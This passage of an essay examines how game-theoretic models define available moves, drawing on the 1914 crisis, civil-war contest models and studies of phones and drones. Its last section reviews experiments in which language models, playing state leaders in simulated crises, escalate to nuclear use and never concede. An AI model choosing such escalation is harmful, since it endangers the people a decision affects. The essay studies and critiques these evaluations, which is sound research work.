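| Germany | Seizing the Belgian city of Liège within days, then attacking France | No |

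Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time and planned to defeat France before Russia finished its slower mobilisation. The forts at Liège blocked railways that the German armies needed, so the attack on them had to begin while the rest of the army was still boarding trains. Each day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not left Germany less time to defeat France.

Germany's available moves depended on staff planning as well as railways. The General Staff had an alternative plan for sending most of the army east against Russia, but stopped updating it in 1913. On 1 August 1914 a mistaken report from London suggested that France might stay neutral, and Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the staff's railway section,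 later published a book arguing that the trains could have done it. If Moltke was right that the eastern move was no longer available, the staff had removed it by not updating the plan, since the tracks had not changed.

Marc Trachtenberg argued in a 1991 article on the meaning of mobilisation that the politicians understood that general mobilisation meant war, and that the plans had not taken control away from them. Bethmann warned Russia on 29 July that further Russian mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise too, and that a European war would then be hard to prevent. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation that day, cancelled it in the evening, and ordered it again the next afternoon after Sazonov persuaded him that war was coming anyway. His hesitation suggests that he saw mobilisation as more than a threat.

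In hypergame terms, the leaders in Taylor's account listed "mobilise and wait" among the available moves, although the German plan had made it impossible for Germany. In Trachtenberg's account, their lists were correct. Some evidence supports a position between the two. Fearon quotes Bethmann worrying on 26 July that France and Britain might support Russia without really believing that "for us mobilization means war". Bethmann knew what German mobilisation meant and doubted that the others did, but he seems to have learned of the planned attack on Liège only on 31 July.

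Trachtenberg has the better case on the Russian decision, because Russia made it after receiving an explicit warning. Taylor is right on the narrower point that once Germany mobilised, there was no time left to talk. That helps to explain why the crisis ended so fast, but not why governments had taken such risks in the weeks before. Moves short of a general war remained available until late July. On 28 July Wilhelm suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, just across its border, and stop there while the powers negotiated. The plan required no German troop trains, but Vienna did not take it up.

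The dispute also affects how much Fearon's short list of moves leaves out. If Trachtenberg is right, "fight" fairly describes Russian general mobilisation and a separate entry for it would add little to the model, whereas on Taylor's account the model omits the move that started the war.

### Threats in public

A government can make its threats more believable by making them painful to withdraw. In a 1994 article, Fearon modelled a crisis in which each side can attack, back down or let the crisis continue at any moment. Backing down becomes more painful the longer the crisis lasts, because people at home punish a leader who retreats after taking a stand. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. It depends on political conditions, such as newspapers that report the threat and elections or rival politicians that can remove a leader who drops it.

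In the private-information example, suppose B publicly declares that it will concede no more than 0.7, and would lose 0.05 at home if it then conceded more. A high-cost B will now accept a demand of at most 0.85. The bold demand is worth 0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.69, to A, so A demands the safe 0.7 instead and there is no war. The declaration works even if B is bluffing about its costs. Such declarations are dangerous when both sides can make them, because two governments may publicly commit to shares that add up to more than the whole prize.

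The evidence that such threats work is mixed. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and backed down than of one who stayed out. In a 2011 study of real crises, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found that leaders usually avoided clear threats that would commit them to act, and that the public cared more about the policy than about whether it matched the leader's words. Trachtenberg looked at about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs decided them. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser reported in 2012 that threats by democracies were no more successful than threats by other states.

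These historical studies face a serious difficulty, because a leader who fears the penalty will avoid incurring it, leaving historians nothing to observe. Still, the experiments show only that voters would punish a leader for backing down, not that foreign governments notice this and give way because of it. An analyst should therefore have evidence from the particular case before giving a government the move "make a threat it cannot withdraw". Adding this move also changes who the players are. Fearon points out that audience costs require a leader who answers to somebody else, so they do not fit a model in which each state is a single decision-maker.

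### Fighting while bargaining

In all these versions, war is a single move that ends the game. The states suffer losses, a lottery determines the winner, and the winner takes everything. R. Harrison Wagner objected in 2000 that most wars end in a negotiated settlement, so fighting is better understood as part of bargaining than as an alternative to it. A state may fight a battle to get a better offer, without intending to fight until one side collapses.

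In Powell's 2004 model, the states can make offers between rounds of fighting. Either side may collapse militarily in each round, and the side making the offers learns something about its opponent from each refusal. When it is unsure of the opponent's strength, it can also learn from the fighting.

An invented extension of the private-information example, without public threats, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that if B refuses A's demand, the two sides fight a skirmish, which costs each a fifth as much as a full war and doesn't affect the odds. A can then make one more demand before full war. A's best opening demand is now 0.76. A high-cost B accepts it, because holding out for a final demand of 0.7 would gain it 0.06 but the skirmish would cost it the same amount. A low-cost B refuses, since the skirmish costs it only 0.02. A can then infer that B has low costs and lowers its demand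 to 0.7, which B accepts. The skirmish happens with probability 0.45, and full war never happens.

The First World War doesn't fit this picture of fighting as a way to learn. In November 1914 Moltke's successor, Erich von Falkenhayn, told Bethmann that Germany could not defeat all its enemies together. The fighting had already corrected the original estimate, but the war continued until November 1918. Commitment problems may explain more of the war's length than missing information does, because each alliance feared how the other would use any strength a compromise left it.

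In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Branislav Slantchev (2005) models mobilisation as a separate move with two effects. A state pays for mobilising whatever happens afterwards, and it becomes more likely to win if there is a war. Earlier signalling models usually had a state either spend money or tie its hands, but not both. With both effects in the model, a state may bluff in equilibrium.

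The second effect shifts the range of deals that both states would accept. In the original example, suppose B mobilises and A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The acceptable range for A moves from 0.5–0.7 down to 0.4–0.6, so mobilising can get B a better deal even if A learns nothing new from it. Russia's general mobilisation in 1914 showed that Russia was serious, but it also shortened the time in which the German plan could work, which gave Germany a reason to attack rather than concede.

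### Results that don't depend on the list

These games give different answers, and it is hard to say which one a real crisis resembles. An election has a fixed order of events, but Fey and Ramsay (2011) point out in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that a crisis has no natural rule about who makes proposals, whether a mediator can join in, or whether a state may attack after the other side has accepted its offer. They cite work in which a small change to the timing of one standard bargaining game let a state avoid the trade-off between a better deal and a greater risk of war.

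The 45 per cent chance of war in the game with one demand depends just as much on which moves the model allows. Suppose a mediator can propose a share of 0.6 for A, which matches A's probability of victory. A prefers this to the 0.5 that war is worth to it, and B prefers 0.4 to the 0.3 or 0.1 that it would get by fighting. Both accept, so war never occurs, although the weapons and the private information are unchanged. But A has no reason to welcome the mediator if it can seize territory and leave B to accept or fight, which is worth 0.72 to A on average. Whether A can do that may depend on whose troops can reach the territory first.

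A modeller can prove some results without choosing a list of bargaining moves. Banks (1990), in *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games*, did so for disputes in which only one side has private information about what it would gain from war. Whatever the bargaining procedure, the more that side expects from war, the better it does in a settlement and the more likely war becomes.

Fey and Ramsay use a theorem called the revelation principle to extend the method to disputes in which both sides have private information. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, we can imagine a referee who privately asks each side what kind of state it is, for example whether its costs are high or low, and then makes the moves that such a state would have made in that equilibrium. A side that lied to the referee would only get a strategy that it could have used in the original game and had no reason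 to use. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the referee's game, and it leads to the same outcome as the original equilibrium. So if no honest game with a referee can guarantee peace, no bargaining game can, however many rounds, envoys and conferences it has.

Fey and Ramsay prove that when states are unsure only about each other's costs of war, a state with higher costs is never more likely to end up at war, and never does better overall, than it would with lower costs. They also show that some procedures can guarantee peace, as the mediator's proposal does.

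Uncertainty about strength is worse because it can make some risk of war unavoidable. Suppose A knows whether it is strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance, while B knows only that the probability of a strong A is one in four. War costs each side 0.1 of the prize. To rule out war, a procedure must give a strong A and a weak A equally good deals on average, because otherwise the type with the worse deal would imitate the other. A strong A needs at least 0.7, so a weak A must get that much too. But B puts A's average chance of winning at 0.5 and will concede at most 0.6, so no procedure can guarantee peace. An outsider could close the gap by adding 0.1 to the prize, and Fey and Ramsay consider subsidies from a third country or an international organisation. Higher costs of war would also help. If war cost each side 0.2, a strong A would accept 0.6 and B would concede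 up to 0.7.

The proofs still require that the prize is divisible, that a settlement wastes none of it, and that each side can always reject a settlement and fight. Both sides must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of state is, and play an equilibrium. The method can't predict who gets the larger share or exactly how likely war is, because these depend on details such as who makes the first offer.

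The most important assumption for 1914 is that nothing a state does during bargaining changes the value of war to it. The theorems cover many diplomatic procedures, in which states can talk, threaten, delay or call in a mediator in any order. They exclude arming, mobilising and gaining by striking first, because each changes the odds of victory or the costs of war. They therefore do not cover Russia's mobilisation on 30 July. Slantchev found that some of Banks's general results fail once mobilisation can change the probability of victory.

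## Civil war: terrain, weapons supply and mobile phones

Arming, which those general results about bargaining exclude, is each side's main decision in most models of civil war and its only decision in many. *Civil War* (Blattman and Miguel, 2010) surveys this work for economists. In the literature it covers, a side's technology of fighting can include skilful leaders, rugged terrain and bases abroad as well as firearms and training, a definition about as broad as Salib and Goldstein's.

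### Effort as a move

In the earlier games, a player usually chose from a few named moves, such as "blockade" or "sail north". In a contest model, each side chooses a number, which is how much of its resources to spend on fighting instead of production. A formula called the contest success function turns the two numbers into a probability of winning. In the most common version, if A's effort is *G*<sub>A</sub> and B's is *G*<sub>B</sub>, A wins with probability

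*p*<sub>A</sub> = *G*<sub>A</sub><sup>*m*</sup> / (*G*<sub>A</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + *G*<sub>B</sub><sup>*m*</sup>).

The exponent *m* measures how decisive an advantage in effort is. If A makes twice as much effort as B, A wins with probability 2/3 when *m* is 1 and 8/9 when *m* is 3. When *m* is close to zero, each side's chance of winning is close to 1/2, however much effort either makes.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, *m* is 1, and each unit of effort costs 1. A's average payoff is 100*G*<sub>A</sub>/(*G*<sub>A</sub> + *G*<sub>B</sub>) − *G*<sub>A</sub>. A should keep adding effort as long as another unit raises its expected winnings by more than 1. These winnings rise at a rate of 100*G*<sub>B</sub>/(*G*<sub>A</sub> + *G*<sub>B</sub>)² per unit of effort. The two sides are alike, so we look for an equilibrium in which both make the same effort *G*. The rate is then 100*G*/(2*G*)² = 25/*G*,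 which equals 1 when *G* is 25. Each side spends 25, wins half the time, and gets 50 − 25 = 25 on average. With B still at 25, A would get about 24.5 if it raised its effort to 30 and about 24.4 if it cut it to 20.

If neither side armed and they shared the prize, each would get 50, but then either side could take everything with a tiny effort. Blattman and Miguel criticize the typical contest model because fighting always occurs in it, while in most countries groups compete for power without a war. The model has no separate decision to fight, since arming and fighting are the same move.

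Adding that decision changes the result to an armed peace. Suppose fighting would destroy 20 of the 100. Once both sides have spent 25 on arms, each expects 40 from a battle and 50 from an equal split, so they can settle. If they always divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning, each still has the same reason to spend 25.

The value of *m* also matters a great deal, because each side's equilibrium effort is 25*m* for values up to 2. At *m* = 2, the two sides' combined effort equals the whole value of the prize. But *m* is hard to estimate, because we can observe who won a war but not how likely each side was to win. Effort is also hard to measure, since it includes money, recruits, and villagers' willingness to hide people. Suppose the stronger side won 80 per cent of a set of similar wars. If it made twice its enemy's effort in each, *m* is 2, but if it made four times the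 effort, *m* is 1.

The formula itself may also be wrong. Blattman and Miguel describe a 2007 model by Fearon in which, above a certain size, each extra rebel makes the group easier for the government to find and so reduces its chance of winning. This helps explain why many small guerrilla groups survive for years without growing. In the standard formula, more effort always helps, so staying small to avoid detection has no advantage.

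### Before there is a rebel side

At the start of a civil war, the government has an army and a treasury, while its opponents may be a thousand angry people who don't know each other. Suppose each of them would gain 10 if the government fell and lose 1 by joining a rebellion, and each person who joins raises the rebellion's chance of success by 0.001. Joining then gives each person an expected gain of 0.01 and a loss of 1, so everyone stays at home. If they all joined, they would be certain to win and each would be 9 better off.

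The collective action problem directly affects the move set. Until somebody solves it, each villager can join the rebellion or stay at home, but there is no single player who can choose to attack the capital. Salib and Goldstein think the problem may not arise for AI systems, since copies with identical goals that can coordinate would act as one decision-maker.

Rebel leaders can recruit fighters by offering wages, loot or protection, by threatening people who refuse to join, or by appealing to ideology and shared ethnicity, as Blattman and Miguel describe in their review. Scott Gates argued in 2002 that the further a leader is from recruits, geographically or socially, the harder they are to supervise and the more likely the leader is to need rewards such as loot. Jeremy Weinstein argued that well-funded groups attract opportunists with little commitment to civilians. In Sierra Leone's civil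 war, the Revolutionary United Front, which lived off diamonds, was much more likely to abuse civilians than the Civilian Defense Forces, which depended on local communities. The way a group recruits may therefore limit what it can do later, because a leader whose fighters joined for loot may be unable to order them to stop looting.

Leaders also have interests of their own. On this point, Salib and Goldstein cite page 11 of Blattman and Miguel's survey. There, Blattman and Miguel only list the possibility that leaders start wars because they don't bear all the losses themselves, then note that almost all theory deals with other causes. Ten pages later, they report a 2007 model by Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli in which one such leader is enough to cause a war between states.

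To illustrate the mechanism, suppose two equal sides hold 50 each, the winner of a war takes everything, and war costs each side 20. Both sides expect to lose from war. But if one leader personally keeps 10 per cent of any gains and bears only 4 per cent of any losses and costs, war is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.8 = 0.7 to him, so he fights. This bias changes his payoffs but not his available moves. The survey's discussion of technology, on pages 9 and 10, would have been a better citation for how to define moves.

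### Hills and weak governments

In a contest model, terrain makes one side's effort count for more. Suppose each unit of rebel effort is worth a fraction *a* of a unit of government effort. With *m* = 1 and a prize of 100, the same method as before shows that each side spends 100*a*/(1 + *a*)² in equilibrium. If *a* is a quarter, each spends 16 and the rebels win 20 per cent of the time. If the rebels move into mountains that double the value of their effort, each side spends about 22 and the rebels win 33 per cent of the time. Helping the weaker side therefore makes both sides spend more. If the sides start out equal, doubling the value of the rebels' effort instead reduces each side's spending from 25 to about 22.

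*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin 2003) is the best-known argument that conditions like these matter more than grievances. Fearon and Laitin argued that weak central governments make insurgency "more feasible and attractive". These governments police the countryside badly and often retaliate against whole communities, which drives people to join the rebels. Rebels can hide more easily if the terrain is rough, the population is large and they know the area better than the government does. A government can also weaken suddenly if it loses a foreign patron.

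Fearon and Laitin found that rough terrain and low income per person were associated with the outbreak of civil war, while ethnic and cultural diversity had little predictive power. They interpreted low income as a sign of a weak state. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler found a similar pattern but argued that poor people give up less when they leave work to fight. In a model, the weak-state interpretation affects what rebels are able to do, while Collier and Hoeffler's affects their payoffs. Blattman and Miguel think the evidence doesn't fully justify either interpretation.

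Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall to study income shocks in sub-Saharan Africa, because war does not affect rainfall. They found that a 5 per cent fall in income growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by up to 10 percentage points, or nearly half. But drought both makes farm work less rewarding and cuts the taxes that pay for soldiers, so knowing that it makes war more likely doesn't tell an analyst whether to change the rebels' payoffs or the government's strength in a model.

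### Weapons and doctrine from abroad

A contest model usually treats effort as one quantity, although rebels with tanks can do things that rebels with rifles can't. *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (Kalyvas and Balcells, 2010) classifies 147 civil wars by the weapons each side used in the first year. In an irregular war, the government has heavy weapons such as artillery and armour, and the rebels fight as guerrillas with light ones. In a conventional war, both sides have heavy weapons, and in what they call a symmetric non-conventional war, neither side does.

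| Way of fighting | Wars starting 1944–1990 | Wars starting 1991–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 67 (66%) | 12 (26%) |
| Conventional | 28 (28%) | 22 (48%) |
| Symmetric non-conventional | 6 (6%) | 12 (26%) |

The periods differ in length, so yearly rates are a useful check. About 1.4 irregular wars began each year in the first period and 0.9 in the second. Conventional wars rose from 0.6 to 1.6 a year, and symmetric non-conventional wars from 0.1 to 0.9. The decline of guerrilla war therefore reflects fewer new guerrilla wars each year, not only growth in the other two kinds.

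Kalyvas and Balcells attribute the change to the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union and its allies had supplied rebels with weapons, advisers and training. They had also helped spread a method, developed by Mao Zedong and others, in which a disciplined party builds support in remote areas and governs them while it wears down a stronger army. Belief in revolution gave people a reason to take the early risks. A group with the same rifles but no knowledge of this method was much less able to sustain a war. When Soviet support ended, many would-be rebels became too weak to fight.

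Other rebels gained options when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up and rival factions inherited parts of the Soviet and Yugoslav armies. Ten of the twelve civil wars in new post-communist states were conventional. Some governments lost options. The president of Congo-Brazzaville largely lost the option of sending in the army when it collapsed in 1992. Party militias such as the Ninjas and Cobras divided up the capital, and the president himself relied on two militias.

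The wars already under way in 1991 fit the explanation fairly well. Irregular wars in El Salvador, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Mozambique ended as outside support and revolutionary hopes disappeared. In Afghanistan, Angola and Somalia, the combatants switched to another way of fighting. The Marxist insurgencies in Cambodia, Peru and Colombia relied mainly on domestic resources and continued, at least for a time.

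Rough terrain did not predict which kind of war took place. This doesn't contradict Fearon and Laitin, who asked whether a war would start, but it does suggest that mountains matter less than weapons in deciding how rebels fight. A move set built from Kalyvas and Balcells's classification could leave out moves that were available but not made, because the classification records only the weapons each side used. Rebels who owned a few guns and kept them hidden would count as having none.

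### What a phone network makes possible

Mobile phones are mainly a social technology, because their effect depends on who calls whom. *Technology and Collective Action* (Pierskalla and Hollenbach, 2013) argues that phones help rebels overcome collective action problems. Leaders can monitor members and pass on orders, and distant groups can coordinate attacks and retreats. The Liberian rebel leader Charles Taylor reportedly used mobile phones to control his commanders. Much of Africa had never had landlines, so mobile phones were often the first way for ordinary people to talk over long distances. Governments already had radios, so they had less to gain from mobile phones.

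To test this, Pierskalla and Hollenbach divided Africa into 10,674 squares about 55 kilometres across. In 2007, 37 per cent of the squares had phone coverage, and in 2008, 3.3 per cent had at least one deadly incident of organised violence. They found that coverage made violence more likely, after allowing for population, income, mountains, distance from the capital and earlier conflict. They found the same when they looked at changes within squares over three years, and when they used differences in regulation and competition between phone companies to isolate the effect of coverage.

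Journalists may hear about more attacks in places with phones. Pierskalla and Hollenbach replied that their data include only incidents with at least one death, which are harder to miss, and that the link between phones and violence was weaker far from capitals, where they would expect under-reporting to make it stronger. But in 2016 Nils Weidmann compared press reports from Afghanistan with military records and found that attacks were more likely to reach the press if they happened within phone coverage. Some of the African result may therefore come from better reporting.

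Weidmann had also co-written the study with the opposite finding, *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann 2015), which used data on Iraq's phone network from 2004 to 2009. Shapiro and Weidmann pointed out that theory alone could not predict the effect of phones, since they help insurgents communicate but also help civilians inform on them and let an army listen in. They compared changes in violence across districts as the network grew, and found that expansion reduced insurgent violence.

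Calling a tip line is safer than walking into a police station in front of the neighbours. Phones also expose the insurgents who use them. According to Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose?*, intercepted calls were key to leading American forces to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of al-Qaida in Iraq. Phones also gave insurgents new ways to set off bombs, according to the same source.

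The contest model can produce both findings. Suppose again that rebel effort counts for a quarter as much as the government's, so that each side spends 16. If phones double the value of rebel effort and do nothing for the government, each side spends about 22. If phones also triple the value of government effort, through tips and intercepted calls, rebel effort counts for a sixth as much as the government's and each side spends about 12. If violence rises and falls with spending, phones increase violence in the first case and reduce it in the second.

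The two results may differ because the authorities were not equally able to act on calls from civilians. Informing on the rebels is a useful move for a villager only if somebody answers the call, believes it and can send troops. American and Iraqi forces had tip lines, interception equipment and soldiers nearby. Pierskalla and Hollenbach doubted that African governments could easily match these capabilities. This explanation seems the most plausible, but neither study tests it directly. Bailard (2015) compared ethnic groups instead of places and found only mixed support for the two mechanisms it examined.

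The insurgents' behaviour complicates the Iraqi result. *Coordination and security* points out that insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked mobile networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that did not do enough to keep the network running. This was strange if phones were hurting the insurgents in Iraq. They may have misjudged the effect, or each small group may have valued its own phones without considering the information that reached the Americans about everyone else. Phones may also have made each attack more useful, so that the insurgents needed fewer of them, in which case less violence would not mean a weaker insurgency.

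### Shutdowns and cheap drones

Switching off the network is another move available to a government that controls it. Access Now, a group that campaigns against internet shutdowns, counted 296 of them in 54 countries in 2024, according to its 2025 report. Myanmar, where the army has been fighting a civil war since it seized power in 2021, had 85, the most of any country. A shutdown stops rebels from coordinating by phone but also stops civilians from informing on them, so a government should gain from it only where the first effect is larger. If the Iraqi finding applied, a shutdown would increase insurgent violence. A government may still want one for other reasons, such as keeping pictures of its attacks from spreading.

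In Myanmar, drones have also given rebels without artillery a way to hit fortified positions from above. Resistance groups began dropping bombs from commercial drones soon after the coup, and in October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies used large numbers of them to help capture army posts. The army later obtained more drones and jamming equipment, which reduced the rebels' advantage. The classification by Kalyvas and Balcells doesn't capture this change well. It counts only artillery and armour as heavy weapons, so a group with hundreds of drones but neither of these would still count as lightly armed.

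### Offers that somebody has to enforce

Any government can also promise rebels a share of power, but rebels will give up their weapons only if they expect to keep it. This is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described.

Suppose the state collects 20 a year for the next five years, or 100 in total. The government is weak this year, so each side would have an even chance of winning a war now, and fighting would cost each side 15. War is worth 35 to each. The government offers the rebels ministries that control half the revenue, which would give each side 50 over the five years. But after one year the government will have rebuilt its army and could take the ministries back without a serious fight, so the rebels can count only on what they receive in the first year. Even if the government gave them all 20 that year, they would do better to fight.

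Suppose an outside force can guarantee the arrangement for four years. The rebels are then sure of 40, and both sides prefer the deal to war. A three-year guarantee would secure only 30, and the deal would fail. An analyst should therefore list "share power for four years" as a move only if some court, army or foreign government can make it last that long. Otherwise the government can credibly offer no more than a payment today.

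Blattman and Miguel list peacekeepers, guaranteed payments from international agencies, and the threat of sanctions or bombing as possible outside guarantees. They say weak institutions are not enough to cause a war, because the balance of power must also be about to shift. If the government in the example were going to stay weak, it would have to keep paying. They also admit that researchers know little about which institutions can enforce such deals.

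The rebels' promises can be just as doubtful. Government posts may make it easier for them to seize full power later, and a leader who signs an agreement may be unable to stop hard-liners from leaving to fight on. Blattman and Miguel cite an argument that this second problem contributed to war in Algeria. Moderates in the Islamist party that won the 1991 election wanted to reassure the army but could not bind the party's radicals. A model that treated the party as one player would include an offer that nobody in the party could make.

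Outside institutions can also remove offers that a government could otherwise make. A government that promises rebel leaders safety if they disarm cannot fully keep that promise once an international court can prosecute them. Blattman and Miguel suggest that the prosecution of Taylor and the indictment of Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, may have made such promises less credible to other rebels. But one of Kony's main reasons for agreeing to a ceasefire and starting talks seems to have been the hope that the court might drop the charges.

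## Language models choosing from a written list in simulated crises

Researchers can use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to run the same simulated crisis as often as they like. They can't do this with a real conflict, for example to find out whether rebels in a civil war would have accepted an offer that the government never made. In a simulation, they tell a model that it leads a state, list the moves it can make, and record which ones it picks. They could also change the list between runs, but they have mostly varied the wording of the crisis instead.

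### Thirty rungs

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. The models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement.

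The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the 44 rungs the strategist Herman Kahn described in 1965. Payne gave the models a description of each rung but not the number assigned to it.

| Kind of action | Rungs | Hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender | 8 | −5 to −95 |
| Return to the start line | 1 | 0 |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 |
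| Nuclear signals and threats, up to one limited strike | 5 | 125 to 450 |
| Nuclear campaign and threats against cities | 4 | 575 to 950 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 |

In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions. These were a minimal concession, a halt to military activity with a ceasefire proposal, five withdrawals ranging from fewer patrols to a retreat of over 100 kilometres, and complete surrender. A player choosing at random would have conceded about 170 times. The mildest action any model took was to return to the start line, which happened 45 times.

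At least one side reached the rung of limited nuclear use, or a higher one, in 95 per cent of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the same percentage to threats. The two are easy to confuse, because Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games. His figure for use may be a little high, since two of the six rungs it covers are threats to strike cities. (The paper had not been through peer review when it appeared, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.)

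The figure also counts every game that includes at least one such choice, so the same behaviour would produce a lower figure in shorter games. Payne lists 28 turns on which a model chose one of these six rungs and the game continued. Even if both players had also done so on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11 per cent of all decisions. If a player had a 9 per cent chance of choosing such a rung at each decision, about 95 per cent of games of average length would include at least one such choice.

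Strategic nuclear war, the top rung of the ladder, occurred three times in Payne's simulation. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. An accident in the simulation replaces a nuclear-level action with one that is one to three rungs higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen the rung just below the top in one game and an "expanded nuclear campaign", three rungs below the top, in the other. The outcome of the second game depended on how finely Payne had divided the ladder, because the accident would have stopped short of strategic nuclear war if there had been one more rung in between.

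### Why no model conceded

Payne finds the unused concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that models may learn in training to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Each action had a number, and on each turn the side whose action had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead won the game. Against a rival at 125, a symbolic concession leaves a gap of 130, while returning to the start line leaves a gap of 125. The concession always does worse on territory than returning to the start line, so it is a dominated move, and larger concessions are worse still. The models could observe the resulting changes in territory even though the numbers were hidden from them.

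Payne's players also had no way to reach the kind of peaceful deal that Fearon modelled. A player could propose a ceasefire, but the other had no move for accepting it. The game ended when one side won enough territory or surrendered, when both chose all-out nuclear war, or when time ran out. The instructions also discouraged giving way. In one scenario, players were told that backing down would trigger a cascade of defections by allies.

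This doesn't explain everything, because the models sometimes returned to the start line, which also loses territory to an aggressive rival. A direct test would be to add a move that ends the game with a compromise if both sides choose it. If the models still never conceded anything, Payne's explanations would look much stronger.

Some of the largest changes in behaviour occurred while the list of 30 rungs stayed the same. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, and won six of its eight games with one. It reached limited nuclear use or higher in 17 per cent of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effects. Schelling's fear of surprise attack was built into the prompt for one scenario, which stated as fact that the side that struck first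 would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

### An earlier list, and a comparison with people

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, used a broader but less detailed list. Eight simulated nations, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from peaceful diplomacy to nuclear attack, and could also send messages. The researchers then sorted the actions by severity and calculated an escalation score.

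"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and all of them escalated suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a simulated nation used nuclear weapons. Newer models have since replaced all five, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

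A nation could launch a nuclear attack only if the simulation recorded that it had nuclear capabilities, which is a simple version of Salib and Goldstein's standard approach. But it could specify only which nation to attack, so a strike on a warship and a strike on a capital were the same move. Payne's ladder separates limited strikes from attacks on cities, and his models used the limited ones far more readily. Dividing nuclear attack into several moves of differing severity may make the mildest easier to choose. The two experiments can't settle this, because their models, rules and scenarios also differed.

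*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. The models and the humans agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. Although the list of actions stayed the same, how aggressive the models were and how many actions they chose depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state the team's actions.

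### The same model with three lists

In two later experiments, models made a single decision instead of playing a whole game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) included 76 crises in which a model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Each of the eight models chose one of the two nuclear options in between 8 and 23 per cent of its answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers.

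In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) scripted nine rounds of a contest between two invented countries and had a model choose the last move, on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no possibility of retaliation.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments.

| Experiment | Moves available | What GPT-5.2 did |
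|---|---|---|
| Payne | 30 rungs, over many turns | Reached limited nuclear use or higher in 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 5 options, once | Chose nuclear use in at most 1.9% of answers |
| Touchent | 11 levels, once | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

The number of options doesn't explain these differences. A player choosing at random would pick limited nuclear use or higher 20 per cent of the time from Payne's list, nuclear use 20 per cent of the time from Jensen and colleagues' list, and a launch 9 per cent of the time from Touchent's. The consequences of the moves seem to matter more. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win and that a launch would bring immediate victory, and did not mention civilians. Jensen and colleagues described a crisis without promising any outcome. A report only that GPT-5.2 "will" or "will not" use nuclear weapons would therefore mostly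 reflect the design of the game.

### Two moves each

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each player just two moves, the shortest possible list. Of 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks, 604 involved several parties whose choices affected one another. A language model, GPT-5.1, matched these risks to six standard two-move games, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. It wrote a story for each match and discarded the weaker ones, leaving 1,535. Fifteen models played through these stories, usually with the same model on both sides.

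In 61 per cent of cases, the models chose the action that was best for the two players together. The average was 77 per cent in chicken, 57 per cent in the stag hunt and 47 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma.

In one story, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. A real minister could also limit some weapons and not others, ask for inspections before deciding, or accept limits only for as long as the rival does. The story allows only four outcomes, while even the small Cuban option table allowed 12. It also describes the limits as verifiable from the start, although verification is probably the hardest part of such a treaty.

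The same two moves can form different games. On average, each risk fitted three of the six games. GPT-5.2 made the jointly best choice 91 per cent of the time in chicken, 59 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 31 per cent in the stag hunt. The same risk could therefore make the model look safe or unsafe, depending on the payoffs in the story.

The six games are also symmetric, so both sides face the same choice with the same possible payoffs. Cobben and colleagues argue that this isolates the problem of cooperation from differences in power. Symmetry is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes the differences in power that an inventory of each side's technology would show.

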